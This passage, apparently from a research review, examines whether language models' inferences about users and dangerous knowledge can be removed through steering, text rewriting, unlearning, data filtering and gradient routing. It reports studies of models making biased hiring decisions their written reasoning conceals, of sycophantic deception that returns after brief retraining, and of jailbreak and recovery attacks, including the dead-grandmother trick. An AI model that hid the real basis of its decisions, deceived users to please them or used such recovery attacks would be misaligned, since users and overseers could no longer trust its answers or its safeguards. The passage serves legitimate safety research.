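Another approach is to make the model treat the user as someone it knows nothing about. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tried this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating an identity, and then sent six messages about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, these were stereotypically associated with a particular group, such as miso soup with Asian users and beer with men.

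The stereotypes strongly affected the hidden states. After six messages with Asian stereotypes, a probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral messages. But when the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture.

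The probes had also learned to recognise introductions that gave no information about the user, such as "Hi, how are you?" Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probes to push the hidden states towards "no information" and then repeated the indirect requests. The table shows how often the answers mentioned only the stereotyped group.

| Model | Stereotyped group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
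| Llama | Hispanic users | 34% | 42% |
| Llama | Asian users | 26% | 32% |
| OLMo | Black users | 33% | 44% |
| OLMo | Men | 27% | 33% |
| Gemma | Women | 40% | 35% |
| Gemma | Men | 35% | 28% |

The push helped with gender in Gemma, but in many other cases it made the models mention the stereotyped group more often, possibly because the probes learned "no information" by comparing plain greetings with greetings that stated an identity. Pushing towards a plain greeting might not cancel a guess the model has built up from later messages.

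The push seems to have given OLMo a new bias towards assuming that users were women, when the aim was to make it assume nothing. The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and checked which group was the most likely ending. The share of conversations with female stereotypes after which "female" was the most likely ending rose from 74% to 99%, while the share of conversations with male stereotypes after which "male" was the most likely ending fell from 95% to 52%.

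The unfinished sentence is also the closest existing test of whether an edited model can still name the attribute. Gemma still could after the edit, with the stereotyped group remaining its most likely ending in 96% of conversations with Asian stereotypes, 96% of those with Black stereotypes and 79% of those with Hispanic stereotypes. Defaulting to the same group for every user could not produce this pattern, so the model was still distinguishing between these users. The direct questions can't test this, because the models had also avoided answering them before the edit.

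Steering worked much better when the user had stated an identity that conflicted with the stereotypes. For example, when a user said he was a man but discussed hobbies associated with women, 46% of Gemma's answers to indirect requests referred only to men. Steering it towards "male" raised this to 81%, and answers that referred only to women fell from 9% to zero. Stronger steering eventually turned the text into gibberish.

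It therefore seems easier to replace a wrong guess with a known fact than to make the model stop guessing. Correcting the guess could help a user with a loan letter who was really 45 and had told the chatbot so, but it wouldn't help someone who left out their age because they didn't want it to affect the reply.

### Decisions about job applicants

The strongest evidence that an edit can stop a model from acting on an attribute comes from hiring experiments, where the attribute belongs to a candidate, not the user. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) gave models real CVs with different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

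The instructions worked in simple tests, where the gaps between groups were close to zero. They stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers found this bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

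This did not show in the models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

For four open models, Karvonen and Marks found the directions that separated the groups and edited the hidden states at every layer and every token. They did not set the measurement along each direction to zero, because in early trials this had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They moved it to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

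new h = h − (h · v − b) v

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on CVs with no name, where the model could infer race only from membership of an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students. The directions used in the edit came from artificial examples about different decisions.

The edit was more consistent than the one in the film study. It covered the whole model instead of a few layers, which may be part of the reason. A yes-or-no decision about two groups is also a simpler target than a list of films.

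The edit reduced general knowledge only slightly in most models. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Hiring decisions changed more. With the realistic details included, Gemma-3 12B recommended interviews for 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the 13.5-point rise is larger than the gaps they were correcting, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. They did not check whether the edited models still chose the better candidates.

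They also did not test whether the models could still identify a candidate's race. Their stated aim was to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts.

Information that stays in a model can start to affect its decisions again. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied open models judging mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with different racial groups. The decisions showed no bias, but the hidden states still encoded the applicants' race. Altering those hidden states changed decisions in one demographic direction and had little effect in the other. Adversarial prompts and light retraining could also exploit the hidden bias. A model can therefore make equal decisions while keeping an intact and usable representation of race. These models had not been given an edit like the one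 for hiring, so the study doesn't show whether such an edit would fail.

### Changing the text instead of the model

Users can't edit a company's model, but they can change what they write before anyone else reads it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* tested two ways to do this. In the first, a language model guesses an attribute and explains which words led to the guess, and then a language model rewrites those words. The process repeats up to five times.

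This anonymiser lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing personal attributes from 71% to about 27% on artificial comments, and from 79% to 30% on real Reddit comments. On the artificial comments, an earlier anonymiser by Staab and colleagues did about as well when it used GPT-4o for the rewriting, and clearly worse when it used the older GPT-3.5.

The benefit varied greatly between attributes. These are the results when Llama 2 13B did the guessing:

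| Attribute | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

A few easily replaced words often reveal a place, while clues to income may run through a whole text. Attributes with few possible values are also easier to guess correctly by chance, and 53% for gender is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

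A judge model rated the rewritten text for meaning, readability and freedom from invented details. The text scored 81 or 87 out of 100 depending on the setup, compared with 92 and 88 for the earlier anonymiser. These scores don't measure whether a chatbot could still give a useful reply. In one of the paper's examples, a man in Montreal who loves James Bond films becomes "a person in a city" who loves "famous movies". A chatbot reading the new version could no longer suggest another spy film. The model that read it still guessed the writer's gender, but now wrongly identified him as a woman.

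The paper's other defence leaves the user's words unchanged and adds a short piece of text that makes a model refuse to guess. On the artificial comments, this cut accuracy from 54% to 2% for Llama 2 7B and from 57% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Optimising the added text requires access to the model's output probabilities, so the researchers could not do this directly on closed models such as GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 7B tended to guess even after starting to refuse, so for that model they used text that steered it towards a wrong answer.

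This is removal only in the weakest sense, because the model refuses to output something it can still infer. When the researchers used GPT-4o to delete suspicious passages before the guessing began, accuracy returned to 24% for Llama 2 and 34% for Llama 3.1.

In the loan letter example, a rewriting tool could correct the user's spelling and remove the mention of exams without making the letter much worse. This would hide clues to the user's age and schooling from every model that later read the message. None of these experiments tried to hide or switch off a belief, such as the user's mistaken one about interest. The only clue to that belief is the remark that the rate is "10% either way", and a tool that deleted it would also keep the model from warning the user about the mistake.

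## Unlearning in the weights, and tests of whether the ability returns

Unlearning changes the model's weights through further training, whereas rewriting messages or editing hidden states leaves them unchanged. People who download the model afterwards get only the changed version, so unlearning could count as removal in the strict sense if the ability is hard enough to train back.

### Three unlearning objectives

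Most methods use two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. Training lowers a combined loss:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss rises when the model gets worse on the retain set or drifts from its original behaviour there, and α sets the weight of this loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

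*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse, making the answers in the forget set less likely:

forget loss = average of log P(answer | question)

If the forget set includes an author's birthplace, cutting the probability of the right answer from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.3. The loss has no minimum, so training keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The model's general performance soon falls to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

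Their own method, *negative preference optimisation* or NPO, compares the model with its original version:

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = P(answer) now / P(answer) originally

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient-ascent update for each example by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. If β is 1, the multiplier starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so examples whose answers have already become unlikely have little effect on further training. On a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, methods based on gradient ascent struggled to make the model forget even 10% of the authors without damaging it. NPO with a retain loss gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of them.

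*Representation misdirection*, or RMU, targets hidden states instead of answers. It changes a few layers so that the hidden states for forget texts move towards a fixed random vector u, scaled by a number c, while those for retain texts stay where they were:

forget loss = average of ‖new hidden state − c u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖new hidden state − original hidden state‖²

The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced this approach together with a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The first version of the approach pushed hidden states towards those of a self-described novice instead of a random vector. That version cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

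### Why user modelling is a poor target

Unlearning benchmarks include attributes such as age, but as facts the model has stored about people. *LACUNA* (2026), for example, includes questions about a named person's age. A model that had lost every such fact could still infer the loan-letter user's age from the message.

A forget set for user modelling would have to represent a skill the model uses in nearly every conversation, and it is hard to say which answers should become unlikely. If the set pairs messages with statements of the user's age, gradient ascent and NPO will train the model not to state the age, which is removal only in the weakest sense. They will train the model to avoid good replies if the set instead pairs messages with replies that suit the user.

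RMU works best on a subject the model can recognise. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), it is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears, it distorts the hidden states for all later tokens. This is tolerable if only questions about pathogens trigger the distortion. But almost every message contains clues about its writer, so using RMU to remove user modelling would distort the hidden states nearly all the time.

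Choosing a retain set is just as difficult. *The WMDP Benchmark*, which used Wikipedia articles, reports that its method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar texts could reteach what the model was meant to lose. A chatbot's retain set would need good conversations, but the replies in them depend on what each user knows and wants, so training on them would teach user modelling again.

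*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning a whole concept or behaviour, which may require broader changes to the model. User modelling is a behaviour, and objectives designed for facts may not suit behaviours. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), an objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

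The toxicity objective uses probes trained at each of nine layers. It changes the weights so that toxic inputs no longer produce hidden states with a component along the probes' directions. A developer could do the same with probes for age or schooling. This would make the erasure part of the weights, but it would still be linear, so nonlinear traces of the attribute could survive, as they do after LEACE.

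### How recovery tests work

The easiest way to test whether the ability returns is to prompt the model differently, for example by rewording a question, translating it or spreading it over several turns. This doesn't change the model's weights, so any ability that returns must still have been in them.

Another kind of test trains the model a little further. If the training examples show the lost ability, it can be hard to tell whether the model has recovered it or learned it from scratch. Harmless or unrelated examples avoid this problem because they cannot teach the ability.

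Compressing the weights can undo unlearning without any examples. Developers often make a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely, which can cancel small changes. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.25, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Compression has restored supposedly unlearned knowledge in some earlier experiments. However, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression alone recovered little when the target was private details such as postcodes.

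Recovering the ability shows that it was still there, but a failed attempt doesn't rule that out, because another method or more effort might have worked.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a way to retrain a model without reteaching it the answers. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation, had the right answer been 1949:

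I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Measuring this directly is impractical, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of different events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model the remaining answers, so it can only undo a general tendency not to output them.

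They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. Three sets of facts came from pre-training: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP with the overlapping ones removed. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

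For facts from pre-training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of about 31%, but that is far below 88%. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining.

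The result was different for a fourth set, made up of invented names and birth years that Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. They originally reported that these facts came back too, but some names in the data had more than one birth year. After they corrected this, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never been trained on these birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so the test detected little remaining knowledge after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers.

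The test can find hidden birthdays in at least some cases. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then tried to remove them by changing only the second half, which left the information in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them make unlearning look more effective than it is. User modelling, like the facts that the methods failed to remove, comes largely from pre-training.

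No one appears to have repeated this test on newer models, but later results are similar. Ataee and Triantafillou cite 2026 studies in which unlearned knowledge returned after retraining on the retain set, or after a single training step. Knowledge unlearned with latent adversarial training also partly returned after brief retraining.

Deeb and Roger's test does not directly apply to user modelling. It requires facts that are independent, so that learning some of them does not help a model guess the others, and they say it does not cover abilities such as coding. A model retrained to guess some users' ages would get better at guessing other users' ages whether or not the unlearning had worked.

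### When the forgotten answer becomes the least likely one

Hu and colleagues tested whether private details survive unlearning. They invented 400 people and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B to memorise each person's birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They then used five methods to unlearn some of these details.

Gradient ascent makes the right answer unlikely, which can reveal it if it becomes less likely than every other answer. When the researchers looked for the least likely characters that could form a valid answer, they often found the answer the model was supposed to have forgotten. After one version of gradient ascent, the model produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, but this method still recovered up to 97% of the postcode information. That figure comes from only five people's postcodes, with four questions about each, and the scoring gave credit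 for every matching character.

Another method, preference optimisation, trains the model to give replies like "I don't know". Restricting the model's output to characters that fit the expected format was enough to recover much of the information. The table shows the error for DeepSeek-7B, where 0% means every answer was right.

| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error when only valid formats are allowed |
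|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

NPO was more resistant to recovery. Restricting the format recovered little, but a wider search still found postcodes closer to the correct ones than the same number of random guesses. Hu and colleagues also found that settings which resisted recovery often made the model much less useful.

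Unlike many others, the study includes a control model fine-tuned on the same data without the details to be forgotten. The recovery methods produced only small chance variations on this model, so what they recovered from the other models was information that unlearning had failed to remove.

These details were also learned in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's test had found little fine-tuned information left after gradient ascent. The studies used different models and data, so they don't directly contradict each other. But retraining might miss information that survives as an answer the model is unusually unlikely to give, so passing one recovery test isn't enough to show that the information is gone.

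User traits with few possible values would be especially easy to recover from a model's wrong answers. If gradient ascent teaches a model never to give a user's correct age group, and there are only two groups, the model will always name the wrong one. Anyone who realises this can reverse the answer.

### Unlearning a persona

User modelling affects replies on every subject, so experiments on unlearning other general behaviours are more relevant than experiments on unlearning facts. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove personas that the model adopts, meaning consistent ways of answering such as being rude or flattering. They did not try to remove the model's picture of the user.

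The experiments used six models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, one instruction was to adopt the unwanted persona and another was to adopt a desirable alternative, such as being honest and supportive instead of sycophantic. The forget and retain sets each contained 400 replies. A judge model then scored replies to new questions, with 100 meaning no sign of the unwanted persona.

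A preliminary experiment on rudeness in Llama-3.1 8B shows how content-based measures can mislead. After NPO, a measure of how much of the original rude answers could be extracted fell from 0.22 to 0.04, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model had become less likely to repeat those answers but was still rude in others. Gradient ascent and RMU scored over 70, but only because most replies had become too incoherent to judge. Only 19 of 250 replies received a valid score after gradient ascent, and only 3 of 250 after RMU.

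PACE, the researchers' own method, first finds the direction in the hidden states that separates the unwanted persona from the desirable one. It then trains the weights using two terms. The first reduces the hidden state's component along that direction when a prompt requests the unwanted persona. The second keeps the rest of the hidden state pointing the same way as it does for the desirable persona. In one test on sycophancy in a Gemma model, removing either term lowered the forgetting score, from 59 with both to 18 with only the first and 15 with only the second.

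The table shows forgetting scores for Llama-3.1 8B. For the last column, an attacker model rewrote each of 50 prompts five times, and the researchers counted the reply that showed the persona most strongly.

| Persona | Original model | NPO | PACE | PACE, strongest of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 8.8 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 49.0 | 100 | 100 |
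| Apathetic | 41.2 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.0 |

PACE removed personas more consistently than NPO but lowered general ability by about 3 to 5 points. Longer conversations brought back little of any persona, and translating the rudeness prompts brought back no rudeness. But rewritten prompts partly restored sycophancy, the persona that depends most on what the user believes. All these tests changed only the prompts, not the weights, so they don't measure how much retraining it would take to bring the personas back.

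### Unlearning deception without losing the context

The experiment in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) is closer still to belief inference, because the behaviour it removes depends on a belief the user has stated. Tang and Khanna used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of their examples paired a factual question with a user's wrong answer and an instruction to please the user. They kept only cases where the model agreed with the wrong answer under this pressure but answered correctly without it. Since the model could already answer correctly, the aim was to remove its tendency to contradict the right answer under pressure.

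Counterfactual distillation trains a model to give the same reply under pressure as it would if asked neutrally. A developer might try to remove user modelling in a similar way, by training the model to answer every message as if it contained no clues about the user.

Counterfactual distillation removed almost all the deception, but it also taught the models to ignore their context. They stopped following some harmless instructions, revealed information they had been told to keep secret, and mentioned the user less often in their written reasoning. Tang and Khanna call this *context blindness*. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics test barely changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have detected the problem.

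Their own method, PACT, adds a sentence or two to the model's reasoning in each training example, acknowledging the pressure and resolving not to let it change the answer. It also trains on a retain set of harmless instructions, personas and secrets. These are the results for the distilled DeepSeek model:

| Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
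|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |

On QwQ-32B, PACT cut deception from 66.6% to 1.0%, and the model kept 28 of 30 secrets, compared with 27 before training. But training also made the models much less likely to accept a correct suggestion from the user when they could not answer a question by themselves. On QwQ-32B, agreement in these cases fell from 82% to 30%.

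Probes could also still detect the pressure in the models' hidden states, and the main change was a shift in the later layers that counteracted it. PACT therefore appears to stop the models from acting on the pressure without removing their ability to recognise it. This would suit the loan-letter user, because the warning about interest depends on that kind of recognition.

Ten training steps on deceptive answers to questions outside the training set reversed the change. On QwQ-32B, the share of test answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive rose from 2.9% to 71.8%, about the same as before unlearning. On the DeepSeek model, it rose from 6.8% to 77.7%, higher than the original 63.1%.

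For comparison, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same brief training and tested them on questions where they had not been deceptive before. QwQ-32B became deceptive on only 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%. The original models are not a true control, because they were already deceptive on other questions, but the gap between them and the unlearned models suggests that the unlearned models were recovering an old behaviour rather than learning a new one. Under the strict definition of removal, PACT suppressed the deception but did not remove it.

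After 100 further steps of training on honest answers, the tested versions remained almost as honest as before. Adding a simulated attack to counterfactual distillation protected the models against ten steps of deceptive training, but stronger attacks still succeeded. The protected models also made even less use of their context. QwQ-32B mentioned the user in 7% of its reasoning, down from 34% with counterfactual distillation alone and nearly 100% originally.

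### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an attempt to unlearn attribute inference or belief inference from a language model's weights. Defences against attribute inference mostly change the text the model receives.

The closest experiment on belief inference damages the weights directly. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights a model needs to solve puzzles about false beliefs. In a typical puzzle, Sam finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what Sam thinks is inside. They identified the weights that most affected performance on these puzzles, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced each selected weight with the average of the other weights in its matrix.

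Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights substantially lowered scores on the puzzles, while changing random weights did not. The altered models were also worse at copying out a passage of text, and most did worse on MMLU, even though perplexity hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way many models track word positions. This fits the lookback experiments, in which models followed beliefs using the same labels that link people to objects. In models that represent position differently, they found no small set of weights with this effect, and one such model improved at the puzzles. The weights they changed therefore seem to support reading in general, including reading about beliefs.

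*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that disabled larger parts of several models. Disabling the parts most associated with reasoning about mental states lowered performance on tasks that require such reasoning. But disabling a control set caused most of the same estimated drop, so only a small part of the damage was specific to those parts.

### What a proper test would need

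A test of whether unlearning has removed user modelling should start with natural conversations from people whose traits are known, because stated cues and conversations written by language models can both give misleading results. Researchers should first confirm that the original model infers these traits by checking its direct guesses when it has time to reason, the assumptions in its replies, and its hidden states. Otherwise, a failure to infer them after unlearning would be weak evidence that unlearning had removed the ability.

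Researchers should leave some attributes out of the unlearning so that they can test them afterwards. For example, they could train the model to stop inferring age and schooling, then test whether it still infers income, location and mistaken beliefs. If it does, it has lost at most two inferences, not the general ability. To test for recovery, researchers could retrain the model to infer age and see whether its inferences about schooling also return. This adapts Deeb and Roger's idea, but the result is harder to interpret because practice at inferring one trait may help with another.

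A control model that never had the ability would show how much this practice helps. Nobody can build a full chatbot that never learned to infer anything about writers, but a small model would be enough. Researchers could train one model on Andreas's invented encyclopedia, in which each article had a single author, and a control on the same statements shuffled between articles. Only the first model would benefit from inferring the author's type.

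The researchers would then unlearn author inference in the first model and train both models on the same labelled examples until they could infer the author's type equally well:

relative cost = examples needed to restore the ability / examples needed to teach it to the control

If restoring the ability took 50 examples and teaching it took 5,000, the ratio would be 1%, which would mean the ability had been suppressed. A ratio near 100% would mean it had been removed. Both models should learn from scratch, since Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove.

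Researchers could estimate how much training a full chatbot needs to learn a new inference by teaching it to infer an invented trait, such as membership of a fictional club whose members favour certain phrases. The comparison would be rough because the invented trait might be much easier or harder to learn than age.

The test also needs a recovery budget, a limit set in advance on the data and computing that recovery attempts may use. Researchers should try rewording questions, training on harmless data, retraining the ability directly, compressing the model, and searching for unusually unlikely answers. They should judge the unlearning by the attempt that recovers the most, because an attacker needs only one method to work. Reporting results at several budgets would show how quickly the ability returns.

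Measuring collateral damage requires examples close to the forgotten ability as well as ordinary text. When Ataee and Triantafillou used the unlearning method RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1 8B, perplexity rose about a hundredfold on related material the model was meant to keep, but did not change on general text. Abilities close to user modelling include responding to traits that users state outright, tracking who knows what in a story, keeping secrets and obeying harmless instructions.

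The loan letter could provide two test cases, one in which the user states that banks charge interest only once and another in which the user only implies it with "its 10% either way". A model that had lost belief inference but kept these related abilities would correct the first user and miss the second user's mistake.

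## What this implies for removing dangerous capabilities in general

Unlearning methods tend to hide abilities instead of removing them. This is as much a problem when a model knows how to make a virus more infectious as when it can guess its users' ages. User modelling is also hard to remove because models use it on almost every text, which is true of only some dangerous capabilities.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper proposed that models used in high-stakes settings should be able to do what their job requires and nothing more. A developer could list the abilities to keep and let the model lose the rest, or list the abilities to remove. Casper's main reason was that nobody can foresee every way a model might fail or be misused, and removing an ability prevents the dangers that depend on it, including those nobody thought of. Casper's examples of what to remove from some models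 included virology, nuclear physics, certain coding skills and human psychology, the last of which would cover much of user modelling.

The proposal distinguished facts, such as the steps for making a weapon, from skills, such as programming, and tendencies, such as lying to users. One reader agreed that models should not be manipulative, but said they should still understand manipulation and notice when a person attempts it. A model that did not understand manipulation would be easier to fool with tricks like the well-known one in which a user asks a chatbot to play a dead grandmother who used to recite forbidden instructions.

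### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Casper thought careful selection of training data was underrated and later helped test it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

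The strictest version dropped all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller set used at the end of training. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the smaller set and kept nearly half of them. The whole filtering process increased the compute used by less than 1%.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they evaluated each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also substantially resisted about 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the missing material. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after training.

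Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's hidden states when a dangerous subject comes up.

Filtering comes close to removal in the strict sense almost by definition, because the control for testing other methods would be a model that was never trained on the text. It does not remove what the model learns from text the filter missed.

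Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still use facts they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary. The researchers point out that people who can find such a paper could read it without a model's help, though this is less reassuring if they need the model to understand it.

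Filtering also seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents. They also suspect that a model sometimes has to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it, which supports the reply to Casper.

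### Confining a capability to weights that a developer can delete

Filters for training data make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Developers who want several versions of a model, each lacking a different capability, also need a full training run for each.

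*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced an alternative that keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues used a version of it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia:

1. Set aside a small part of every layer for biology. They used one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.
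2. When an article carries the label "biology", let it change only the weights in that part.
3. For some of the other articles, switch that part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. Train on the remaining articles in the usual way.
5. When training ends, set the weights in that part to zero.

The method needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The researchers then retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. They did the same with models whose biology knowledge had been removed by other methods.

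| How the model lost biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

If the most heavily filtered model is the control, restoring biology knowledge after RMU took about 14% as much training as teaching it to the control, and restoring it after gradient routing took 100% as much. By that standard, gradient routing removed the knowledge, while RMU only suppressed it. But the model was tiny by current standards, and the test measured how well it predicted encyclopedia articles, not what it could help someone do.

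Gradient routing also works when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of it. Training on the labelled stories had stored Spanish in those weights, and training on the unlabelled ones then mostly changed the same weights.

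In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built models of up to 5 billion parameters with four detachable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run gave roughly the same results as training five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computation.

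The researchers measured what remained as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the removed subjects equally well. When half the training data had no labels, that share was about 60% after switching off the modules and 85% after filtering. Even a model that has never seen any virology scores well above zero, because knowing English helps it predict a virology paper. The difference between filtered and ordinary models grew with size, which suggests that larger models depend more on text about the subject. The researchers tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, a far weaker attack than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

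Building a separate module for each subject becomes impractical when there are millions of subjects someone might want removed. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as something they might need to delete later. In each layer of their model, 500 neurons are always active and another 8,000 form a shared pool. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title selects which 100 neurons from the pool are active for that article.

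Suppose that only one article gives the date of a village fire. The always-active neurons start to learn the date, but training on every other article keeps changing them. Each of the village article's own neurons is active for only about one in 80 of the other articles, so those articles change it much less, and the date ends up stored in these neurons. A fact that appears in many articles is stored in the always-active neurons instead. To make the model unlearn an article, the developer stops switching on that article's 100 neurons.

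Switching off an article's neurons mostly removed the facts that appeared only there and kept those it shared with other articles, much the same result as retraining without the article. Some facts stated only in the deleted article survived, but the retrained model could also work these out from other text. After the neurons for the Harry Potter books were switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas ten steps of retraining undid NPO. The design did not lower scores on four standard benchmarks, but it can only delete sources that the developer defined before training.

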